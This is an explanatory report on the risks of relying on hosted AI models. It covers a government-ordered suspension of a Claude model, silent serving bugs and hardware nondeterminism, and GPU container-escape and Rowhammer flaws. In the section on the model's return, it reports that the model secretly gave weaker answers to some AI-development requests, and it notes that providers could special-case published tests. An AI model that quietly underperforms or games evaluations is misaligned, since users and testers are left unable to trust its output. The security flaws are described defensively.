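Products that offered Fable as one choice among several lost only that choice. GitHub removed it the same day from Copilot, its coding assistant, and kept the other Claude models (GitHub, 2026). At GitLab, a rival site for storing and developing code, users who selected Fable got an error, and the failed requests raised error rates in the services behind the chat. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) reports that engineers fixed this by removing the model from the product, and that users then had to select another by hand. The hosting company Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" Fable would return.

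The obvious substitute was Opus 4.8, which Anthropic recommended in its error message, but it was not always reliable either. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a fault of just under an hour on 17 June, Anthropic reported a 70-minute fault on 19 June, and Anthropic's *Opus 4.8 errors* (2026) records another on 20 June. Customers switching from Fable may have overloaded it, but Anthropic gave no cause.

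The withdrawal did less damage than some accounts claim, because Fable had been on sale for only three days, companies were still designing systems around it, and Opus 4.8 was available throughout. In Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, for example, the head of an Indian security firm says that companies had to return to older testing tools and manual code review, so repairs would take weeks instead of hours. The losses would have been far worse if Anthropic had withdrawn a model that customers had spent a year building on.

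Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of US companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

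In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the parties negotiated these terms privately, which leaves the next company with no rules to follow. That company's customers also have no rules to go by and cannot tell which model might be withdrawn next.

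### The Pentagon's ban on a working component

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the company would not drop those exclusions. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the formal designation followed in March. The Atlantic Council notes that the US usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries.

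In this case, Claude still worked and Anthropic still sold it, but the order required military contractors to stop using it. How much they had to remove was disputed. Hegseth first said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic read the formal notice as covering only the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts. On that reading, a contractor could keep using Claude in its payroll department but not in software it was writing for the army. It would still have to find every tool that called Claude, including other vendors' products, and ordinary dependency lists do not show which online models a product uses.

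The Pentagon's argument was about developer control. It did not want a supplier's terms of use to determine what the military could do with a model it had bought. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the government was punishing it for saying so. The Pentagon had a reasonable case for choosing a supplier with different terms, and it soon did so by signing a contract with OpenAI. It is much harder to see why a disagreement over two clauses made Claude a threat to every contractor's supply chain.

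The courts have split so far. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation based on a different law. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious. According to the Atlantic Council, the litigation was still under way in July, so a contractor that wanted to be safe would probably have had to act before a final ruling.

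### The same name, a different service

When Fable returned in July, customers accessed it under the same name as before. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, says the model was the same and only the safety classifiers had changed. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. The new classifier stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead.

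The provider can therefore change the input that reaches a fixed model version, or the output the customer receives, without changing the weights. A developer who tested a coding tool on 10 June and again on 2 July could have got different results with identical code, prompts and model name.

Customers could see that switch, but at launch Anthropic also had Fable give weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced language models, and did not tell users when it did so. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document, according to aicentral. Developers noticed within hours. Within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to announce every such substitution, but it kept the restriction. Testers need these announcements because, if they don't know that a different system answered, they will blame the prompt for the weaker answer.

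### How an application becomes tuned to one model

Developers adjust prompts by trial and error until a particular model does what they want. They then set filters to match its usual wording and base their tests' pass marks on its usual scores. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no file records these dependencies on the model, so no tool warns the developer when one breaks.

The leave-policy chatbot's prompt instructs the model to say "I don't know" when the documents contain no answer, and the application forwards any reply with those words to the personnel department. If a new model writes "The policy doesn't cover this" instead, the answer is just as honest, but the application doesn't recognise it and the personnel department never receives the employee's question. Automated tests may miss this failure if they check only that the model doesn't invent a policy.

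The best-known study of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and reported a fall in prime-number accuracy from 84% to 51%. The first version of the paper reported a larger fall, from 97.6% to 2.4%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that every number in that first test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "not prime", without checking any of them. They argued that GPT-4 had mostly changed its guess, not lost a mathematical skill. Chen and colleagues later added an equal number of composite (non-prime) numbers, which produced the 84% and 51%. Always giving the same answer on this mix scores 50%, so the 51% in June is about what we would expect if Narayanan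 and Kapoor were right.

The same study found that the share of GPT-4's code that would run directly fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that this did not make the code worse, but a change in behaviour can break an application even if the new model is better. In this case, a program that ran the model's output directly would have stopped working.

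Chen and colleagues could make the comparison because OpenAI kept both versions available under dated names. Large providers still commonly sell fixed versions alongside general names that they can point at a newer model, and a developer who uses a general name has in effect agreed to automatic updates. A fixed version only postpones the change until its retirement date. Anthropic's 60 days' notice is enough time to adjust a chatbot's prompts but may be too little for a hospital or bank that needs formal approval for each change. It gave developers no protection in the June 2026 withdrawal.

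### A second provider

The LiteLLM gateway offered Fable from its first day through Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Amazon (LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*). All four depended on Anthropic's permission to supply the model, so the order cut them off together, and even a customer with accounts at all four lost access. Having several sellers helps when one seller's data centre fails, but a customer who loses Fable itself needs a different model.

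The fallback model also must not depend on whatever is likely to fail. Zheng's sample code sets Vercel's gateway to try Opus 4.8 and then Sonnet 5 if Anthropic refuses a request to Fable. This works well when an overcautious classifier blocks a request. It would fail if Anthropic closed the customer's account, since all three are Claude models. An OpenAI model would cover that case, but OpenAI is subject to the same government, as the limited launch of GPT-5.6 showed.

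This affects European companies most. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026), Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, says that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a US cut-off seriously and that no alternative was ready. Birchall cites a survey in which 43% of UK organisations still put cost and performance ahead of keeping AI work in the UK. Warner advises companies to reduce their most critical dependencies first and not to attempt complete independence, which seems right given what a frontier model costs.

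Whether a tested fallback is worth its cost depends mainly on how long it would take to improvise one. Suppose that keeping a second model's prompts and tests up to date costs $20,000 a year, and that an outage costs $10,000 per working day. A customer with no substitute would have lost 12 working days in June, or $120,000, so the fallback would save money if the chance of such a withdrawal were more than one in six each year. If the same customer could have switched in three days without preparation, it would have lost $30,000, and the fallback would save money only if the yearly chance were more than two in three.

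The same fallback also covers ordinary faults, which are more common than government orders. On 16 July, errors in Fable at GitHub's supplier lasted four and a half hours and affected 31% of requests at their peak. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) notes that Copilot users could avoid the errors by choosing another model or the automatic setting.

### A model of one's own

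Saving a copy of an open-weight model is the only remedy that restores a company's ability to keep using a component. It also prevents unannounced changes, because nobody else can alter the weights or the filters. In exchange, the company takes on the risks of hidden code and hidden behaviour, and must maintain the serving software itself.

The company also needs somewhere to run the model. Keeping GPUs idle for an emergency is expensive, so a small company would do better to store the weights, check every few months that they still load, and plan to rent machines when needed. But if many firms lose the same online model on the same evening, they may all try to rent machines at once. A company worried about US orders should also check who owns the cloud provider.

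The saved model may be weaker than the one it replaces. This matters little for questions about parental leave, because the retrieved passage already contains the answer, but it matters much more for coding tasks that an agent works on alone for hours, the kind customers wanted Fable for.

### What a contract can and cannot promise

No contract could have kept Fable running, because a supplier has to obey the law whatever it has promised. A contract can still provide for refunds and set a longer notice period for voluntary retirements. It can also require notice when the supplier changes its classifiers or sends requests to a different model, which a promise about model versions alone would not cover.

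Cesarano and Monperrus propose going further, with contracts that bind the supplier to a particular version, identified by a hash. The customer still could not inspect the servers, so it would need an auditor or signed statements from the hardware to confirm that the supplier was running that version. For now, probably only very large customers could negotiate such a contract.

The customer may have its own legal duties after a withdrawal. In June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to reroute any connection to the suspended models, to check whether their vendors might still send requests to those models, and to record when access stopped and which model took over. This record is useful even without a legal dispute, because if users complain in August about answers from June, the company will want to know which model wrote them.

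### Test questions that are ready before the change

A standing test set is a fixed collection of questions, with a way to mark the answers, that a developer runs on every candidate model. The chatbot's test set might contain 200 real questions from employees. It should include both questions the chatbot ought to answer and questions it ought to refuse because, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, a model that refuses everything would get full marks on a set of only improper questions.

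Small differences in the score are hard to interpret. Suppose the old model answers 190 of the 200 questions correctly and the fallback answers 184. Looking at individual questions, the fallback got eight wrong that the old model had got right, and two right that the old model had got wrong. If the models were equally good, each of those ten disagreements could have gone either way, like a coin toss, and a result at least this bad for the fallback would still turn up about once in 18 tries:

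chance of 8 or more out of 10 = (45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 = 5.5%

So the test is only weak evidence that the fallback is worse. The developer would learn more by reading the eight answers. If all eight failed because the model wrote "The policy doesn't cover this", changing one filter would fix them.

Running the same questions every week on the model already in use can also reveal changes the provider did not announce. Providers could in theory recognise a published test and treat it specially, so the company should keep its questions private.

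### Switching through a gateway

A gateway makes most of this easier, because the company lists its fallback models once and the gateway switches all the company's applications to a fallback when the first choice fails. But the gateway cannot rewrite prompts or filters for the new model, so an automatic switch to an untested fallback may replace an obvious error message with wrong answers that nobody notices.

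The gateway's operator can also withdraw a model. A service called LLM Gateway suspended Fable across every provider that served it, citing a usage-policy matter with Anthropic (LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*). Its customers lost the model while Anthropic was still selling it to others. They would have had the same problem if attackers had compromised the gateway, as happened twice to LiteLLM.

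A company can guard against this by keeping a direct account with at least one provider and occasionally testing that its most important application can use it. The key for that account should be stored outside the gateway, where only a few people can access it.

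## Claude's quality faults in 2025: one model on three kinds of chip

A company with a direct account and a fixed model version can still get worse answers if something goes wrong on the provider's servers. This happened to some of Anthropic's customers in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that ran Claude. There was no attacker, and nobody had decided to change the models.

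Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It sells access through its own API and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Using three kinds of chip gives it more capacity in more places, but each needs its own software beneath the model. Anthropic aims for equally good answers on all three.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Models | Dates in 2025 |
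|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Mainly Anthropic's own services, rarely the two clouds | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a fix on 4 September that reached every platform by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | TPU servers for Anthropic's API | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August for Opus, 25 August–2 September for Sonnet |
| Compiler bug | TPU servers for Anthropic's API | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku and 12 September for Opus |

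### Requests sent to the wrong servers

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). Those servers gave worse answers, though Anthropic does not explain why. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests there. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

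About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can reach that many people because each person sends so many. If 0.8% of requests go astray independently, someone who sends 45 has this chance of losing at least one:

1 − 0.992⁴⁵ = 30%

Anthropic's routing is "sticky" and tends to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first, so the real requests were not independent. Some users therefore got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted requests also varied with where customers bought access, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

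### Thai characters in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

In an earlier notice, quoted by the blogger Willison, Anthropic said a rollout of its serving software had caused 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1, ending at 02:00 UTC on 28 August. Anthropic had by then reversed the rollout for that model. The dates fit those of the corrupted output. If this was the same fault, Sonnet 4 kept producing stray characters for five days after Anthropic repaired Opus 4.1.

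### How the most likely word went missing

To produce each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary. In a step called token sampling, software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. To avoid nonsense, Claude's software first narrows the choice to the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. At a "temperature" of zero, which removes the randomness, it should always pick the most probable token.

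Suppose a chatbot has written "You can take 26", and the probabilities for the next word are 90% for "weeks", 6% for "days" and 3% for "months". With a threshold of 0.99, the software keeps these three. If a bug then removes "weeks", the software chooses "days" two times in three and "months" otherwise. The answer is wrong but reads well, and it triggers no error message.

Rounding could make Claude's most probable token vanish like this. Claude calculates its probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.125 apart (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*). The 32-bit format fp32 is far more precise.

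A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip and often rearranges the work to make it faster. Google's XLA is the compiler for TPUs. Part of a TPU natively uses fp32, so XLA by default may carry out some bf16 steps in fp32 instead. The extra precision causes trouble when two steps have to agree. Suppose the best token scores 20.30, which bf16 rounds to 20.25. One step works in fp32 and computes a highest score of 20.30. The next step keeps only tokens that score at least that much, but it uses the rounded score of 20.25 for the best token and so discards it. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic describes a mismatch of this kind.

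Anthropic first noticed in December 2024 that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and its engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mismatch in precision, rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which they believed they no longer needed.

The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a different operation, approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but makes small mistakes among the least probable ones, where they hardly matter. For some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors.

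Anthropic's engineers had repaired a real fault in a sensible way, yet some answers got worse because of a remaining flaw in Google's XLA compiler. Anthropic could stop using the affected operation, but it needed Google's XLA team to help repair the compiler.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, checks some outputs by hand and tries the change on a small group. None of this revealed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a stray character in the middle of a calculation may not change the final answer.

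The routing fault was also too rare at first for a benchmark to detect. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally answers 90% of test questions correctly and the wrong servers halve that to 45%. If 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the average falls by 0.36 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 0.95 points. The developer would need roughly 28,000 questions to distinguish the drop from chance. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the average would fall by more than seven points. A test of 1,000 questions would easily detect that, but only if the test requests went through the same routing as customers' requests.

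Users noticed the faults before tests detected them, but their reports were confusing. Each fault had different symptoms and appeared at a different rate on each platform, so together the faults looked random. Complaints jumped on 29 August, and Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Its privacy rules protect customers by limiting when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, but they also kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers.

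The compiler bug was even harder to diagnose. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Meanwhile, the servers kept running and returning answers. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems typically keep running like this when a part is mismatched, whereas ordinary software more often produces a visible error.

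### What Anthropic repaired

Anthropic corrected the routing. It also replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, which no longer slowed the system as much as it once had, and moved some additional operations to fp32. It accepted a small loss of efficiency from these two changes and warned that some customers might need to readjust their sampling thresholds.

Anthropic's releases now have to pass a test for unexpected characters. The company also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Those continuous tests matter most for the routing fault, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server would not have detected it.

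Customers did not learn the details of the routing fault until 9 September, five weeks after it began, when Anthropic described it on the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025). In the same update, Anthropic said the sampling problem was resolved, but three days later it found that the problem also affected Opus 3.

Such problems continued despite new tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a later decline in quality to three product changes that did not affect the API. One of them kept deleting Claude's earlier thinking (Willison, 2026).

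### Healthy chips also disagree

Comparing a TPU's output directly with a GPU's is not necessarily a better test than a benchmark, because two chips that work correctly can give different outputs. The order of addition affects the rounding, which is also why honest repeats of a training run can differ. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010.

A model's calculations consist largely of sums with thousands of terms. Chips split these sums into groups to work on them in parallel, and the grouping depends on the chip and its software. Fuadi and colleagues isolated the effect of this grouping by running one multiplication from a model on an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210. With each maker's usual routine, about 95% of the results differed between the two chips. When the researchers made both chips add the terms one at a time in the same order, all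 15,552 results matched exactly.

The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by 0.01 points. Once the chosen word differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. If each token had a one in 2,000 chance of such a switch, a 300-token answer would have a 14% chance of changing somewhere, and a 5,000-token answer would have a 92% chance. This helps explain why models that write out long reasoning vary more.

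### How much the chip changes

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small models at temperature zero on NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100 chips. Depending on the model and the test, the output text differed between at least two of the chips on 31% to 100% of problems.

Measured agreement between different makers' chips can depend on how strictly outputs are compared. Fuadi and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten of an 8-billion-parameter model's output scores were bit-for-bit identical on NVIDIA and AMD chips. *Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reported 99.8% agreement between the same two makers, but it counted two outputs as equal if they differed by less than a small tolerance.

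Wen and colleagues tested 100,000 artificial models, assembled from pieces of about 4,000 real ones. Agreement with the same NVIDIA baseline was 99.6% for Intel, 95% for Huawei and 86% for a Mac. Some of these gaps came from faulty or differently designed operations, not just rounding. Compiling the models also changed the results for about 1.1% of them on the Mac and Huawei chips. Random combinations of parts are harsher tests than ordinary models, so these rates don't predict how often a real chatbot would fail.

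A model's text can differ between chips without being worse. Yuan and colleagues' most striking figure is a 9% standard deviation in accuracy across 12 hardware settings, but it comes from a mathematics test with only 30 problems, where one answer is worth 3.3 points. When the researchers had the model answer each problem 64 times and averaged the scores, the standard deviation across six settings was about 0.4 points. Chip differences of this kind mostly add noise, which is harmless on average but makes a real fault harder to detect.

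### How much the serving software changes

Serving software can make a larger difference than the chip. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on the same H100 chip with five serving programs and a reference program, Hugging Face's Transformers. One small reasoning model scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems with Transformers and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally.

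The main causes were Ollama's penalty on words the model had already used and the extra token it added to the start of the prompt, not rounding. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing the extra token raised it by 7.4 in a separate test. A developer who discovers such settings can correct them. The remaining numerical differences were smaller and did not consistently favour any program.

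The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) also differed by 8.9 points depending on the program. A safety test on the researchers' software may therefore not be enough to show how safe the model is on the software that customers use.

A model's output can vary even when the same program runs it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the routine that calculates attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. This altered the text produced for 39% to 55% of prompts.

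Buyers of hosted models face all these differences at once. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B and found a gap of 4.8 points in overall quality. The gap on a mathematics contest was 9.5 points, but that is only about three of the contest's 30 problems.

Some differences are plain bugs. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) found that over 35% of bugs in five serving programs did not cause a crash. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved cases of silent errors in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. About a fifth came from numerical precision alone, and the rest came from mistakes at every level of the software. In one vLLM case, Google's Gemma 3 model correctly priced three parts of a lunch order at $15, $3 and $2, then added $15 three times. The bug cut the model's score on a common-sense test by nearly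 30%, and developers spent months looking in the wrong places.

### Testing every combination

Passing a test on one combination of model, compiler, serving software and chip does not show that another combination would pass. Five models on three kinds of chip, with four batch sizes and two context windows, already make 120 combinations. Few developers have the resources to evaluate all of them fully, but they can run a short, sensitive test on each and reserve the full evaluation for the most heavily used.

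Some combinations can share a test. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found identical internal values on two versions of NVIDIA's H100 and on the H200, which all have the same basic design. The values match only when the software and settings are also the same.

A sensitive test can compare values inside the model, without relying on a wrong answer to reveal a fault. Gu and colleagues' tool, Ekka, runs the same prompts through a suspect program and a trusted one, matches up their parts and compares the values each part produces. It allows for normal rounding error and looks for the first part where the difference jumps. In a benchmark of real faults, it found the cause on the first attempt 80% of the time, at about $30 a case. The fault still has to occur during the test, and Anthropic's compiler bug often did not.

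Another approach is to remove the harmless differences, so that any remaining difference points to a fault. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition in the layers that do most of a model's arithmetic. Those layers then gave identical results on all three NVIDIA chips, and only one problem in one of 12 test series still produced different text. The method runs in fp32, and nobody has shown that it works across chips from different makers, so it would not have let Anthropic compare a TPU with a GPU. Matching outputs could also all be wrong in the same way.

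The test must also stay the same. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's prompt template inserted the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the chips appeared to disagree on up to 37.6% of problems where their results should have matched.

Old workarounds need their own tests. Anthropic's workaround dealt with a simple symptom, a missing top token, and hid another bug that produced the same symptom. Testing for that symptom across all the usual batch sizes might have caught the hidden bug before release. Removing the workaround separately from the rewrite would also have made the cause easier to trace.

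A company that runs an open-weight model on rented machines can rerun a fixed set of tests whenever the cloud provider changes the chip or driver, and log the chip and driver used for each answer. If it buys the same model from a hosting service, it can compare the service's answers with those from its own copy. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes a statistical test of whether two such samples of answers could have come from the same model. Claude's customers have no copy of its weights, so they can only track the quality of its answers over time and report any decline.

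## NVIDIA's GPU software: one flaw shared by many clouds

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers reported several flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, an open-source program that connects containers to GPUs. The flaws could let one cloud customer take over a machine that runs another customer's model, and tests of the model's answers would not show whether this had happened. Many clouds use the toolkit, so a customer who changed clouds could easily have moved from one flawed copy to another.

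### From the container to the circuit

Suppose the company with the leave-policy chatbot runs its open-weight model in a container on a rented machine, called the host. All the containers on a host share its operating system, which is supposed to stop them from reading each other's files and which blocks their access to the GPU by default. When the chatbot's container starts, the toolkit gives it access to the GPU and the files it needs to use the driver. The GPU's firmware and circuits are below the driver.

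| Layer | Who can write a repair | Who installs it on a rented machine |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The company for its own code, other suppliers for the rest | The company |
| Container Toolkit | NVIDIA, or in principle any programmer | The cloud provider, or the company if it manages the host's software |
| Driver | NVIDIA | The cloud provider, or the company if it manages the host's software |
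| Firmware | NVIDIA | The cloud provider |
| Circuit | Nobody, once the factory has made the chip | Nobody, though the provider can replace the chip |

The toolkit's open licence lets a company repair its own copy, but the company can't install that copy on a host the provider manages.

### A check that came too early

The toolkit runs on the host with full privileges while the container starts. It handles files that came with the container and that an attacker may have prepared. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz found a flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in how the toolkit handled these files. After the toolkit checked a harmless file, but before it used the file, an attacker could replace it with a link to the host's own files. The container could then read everything on the host and go on to take control of it.

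The danger was greatest at AI services that let customers run their own containers on shared machines. A company with its own machine was also exposed if someone there ran a malicious container image, even on a machine not reachable from the internet. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments, though many of those presumably never ran a stranger's container. Its later tests provide stronger evidence, showing that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers. At some of them, an attacker could have taken over a whole cluster of machines that different customers shared.

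NVIDIA released a fixed version, 1.16.2, on 26 September 2024, 25 days after Wiz reported the flaw. According to AWS's *Issue with NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2024-0133)* (2024), the company built new machine images, the software from which its rented machines start, and on 1 October told customers of three services to switch to them. Customers who missed the notice could keep running the old toolkit.

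NVIDIA's own security team and researchers at Trend Micro, another security company, both found that the repair was also incomplete. *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* describes the remaining gap, which NVIDIA closed in version 1.17.4 in early 2025. Even that version is vulnerable if the user turns on an optional feature that lets the toolkit take certain libraries from the container, so the second repair seems to have worked largely by switching that feature off. Companies that had promptly installed 1.16.2 spent months with a flaw that their records probably listed as fixed.

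### The second escape, and a third flaw

CVE-2025-23266 came from a different mistake. The toolkit ran a helper program on the host with full privileges, and the helper accepted settings from the container's image. One of those settings could make it load the attacker's code. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, an attacker needed only a malicious file and three lines of instructions for building the image.

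Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin 59 days later, on 15 July. On 17 July, Amazon issued an advisory for its version of Linux (AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025)), and Wiz published a working demonstration of the flaw. Users therefore had two days after the bulletin to update before anyone could copy the demonstration. Those who could not update that quickly could turn off the faulty helper.

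The 2024 flaw did not affect users who connected their containers to the GPU by a newer method, the Container Device Interface. The 2025 flaw affected that method too, in older versions of the toolkit.

A third flaw, like the first, left a gap between checking something and using it. Red Hat's *Bug 2496027 (CVE-2026-24260)* (2026) dates the report to 1 July 2026. The flaw affected versions up to 1.19.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards, so users had to install 1.19.1.

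Wiz's accounts describe its own demonstrations, not criminal attacks. The company sells cloud security and has an interest in publicizing threats, but NVIDIA confirmed the flaws. Wiz's main advice is never to rely on containers alone to keep customers apart. A virtual machine, which has its own operating system, is a stronger barrier. If each customer has a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container is still inside their own. Google's gVisor, which adds a layer of protection around containers, did not fully stop the 2024 flaw.

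### Why a second cloud may add little protection

The company might rent from two clouds so that it can switch if one is compromised. Suppose each cloud has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

Now suppose half of each cloud's risk comes from a component they share, such as the toolkit. There is a 1% chance that this component fails and affects both clouds, plus a small chance that each fails for its own reasons:

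0.01 + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 1%

The company expected a joint failure once in 2,500 years but faces one about every 100 years. Adding the second cloud halved the risk, from 2% to 1%, instead of cutting it by a factor of 50 as the company thought. The timing is also worse, because a flaw in a shared component becomes public for both clouds on the same day, while two unrelated failures in one year may be months apart, leaving time to switch.

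These figures are invented. The real ones would be hard to find because clouds rarely publish a full list of their software, but a company can ask each provider whether customers share machines and, if so, whether a virtual machine separates them. Two clouds that use the same toolkit are a much safer pair if one of them doesn't rely on it to keep customers apart.

### One wrong bit in a model's weights

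Patching the toolkit does not protect against a weakness in the GPU's memory. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in tightly packed rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows so rapidly that charge leaks from a neighbouring row and a 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse. This lets the program change data it has no permission to access.

Researchers had studied Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that it also works on the NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds rent out. The attack flipped only eight bits in the parts of memory tested, but one flip was enough to ruin a model.

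The weights in their test were 16-bit numbers, stored much like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps the values the model adds to it. Across five image-recognition models, the worst of 50 attempts on each cut average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%. When the changed bit was one of the digits instead, accuracy barely changed.

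The attacker had to take turns with the victim on the same GPU, and the victim's software had to reuse memory that the attacker had just released. The researchers did not test a language model, and they produced no wrong bits on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080. The chatbot's standing test set would immediately reveal a fall to almost zero, but damage that made only some answers worse would be much harder to trace.

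The Hacker News (2025) reports that NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits so that the GPU can repair a wrong bit. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed the AI programs in the researchers' tests by 3% to 10%. To get the output of 100 cards with ECC on, a company would have to rent 103 to 111. The added expense is modest for stopping the attack, but it explains why many systems leave ECC off.

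### The attack that got past error correction

The remedy, ECC, worked for about a year. In 2026, three research teams first showed that wrong bits in GPU memory could give an ordinary program control of the whole host, but ECC still stopped all three attacks. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then found, in *GPUThor*, how to concentrate memory reads on the rows that cause errors. On an A6000 with ECC off, they got 114,488 wrong bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

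ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit in each block of 16 bytes and detect two. When it detects two, the GPU stops all its work and needs a reset. With three wrong bits, ECC may misidentify which bit is wrong, so the GPU changes a correct bit and keeps running. With ECC on, the attack forced a reset about once an hour. After four days of preparation, it could also take control of the host in under two minutes.

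The GPUThor researchers caused bit flips on four kinds of card, but they tested the attack with ECC enabled only on the A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly says they defeated ECC on all four. They had rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on, so those customers could not have followed NVIDIA's advice.

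The attack produced no wrong bits on the newer cards the researchers tried or on cards with HBM, the type of memory in most large AI data centres. The Next Web suggests that the A100, a server GPU, may still be at risk because it uses the same class of error correction. An attacker would first have to cause enough wrong bits in the A100's HBM, which nobody in this research has done.

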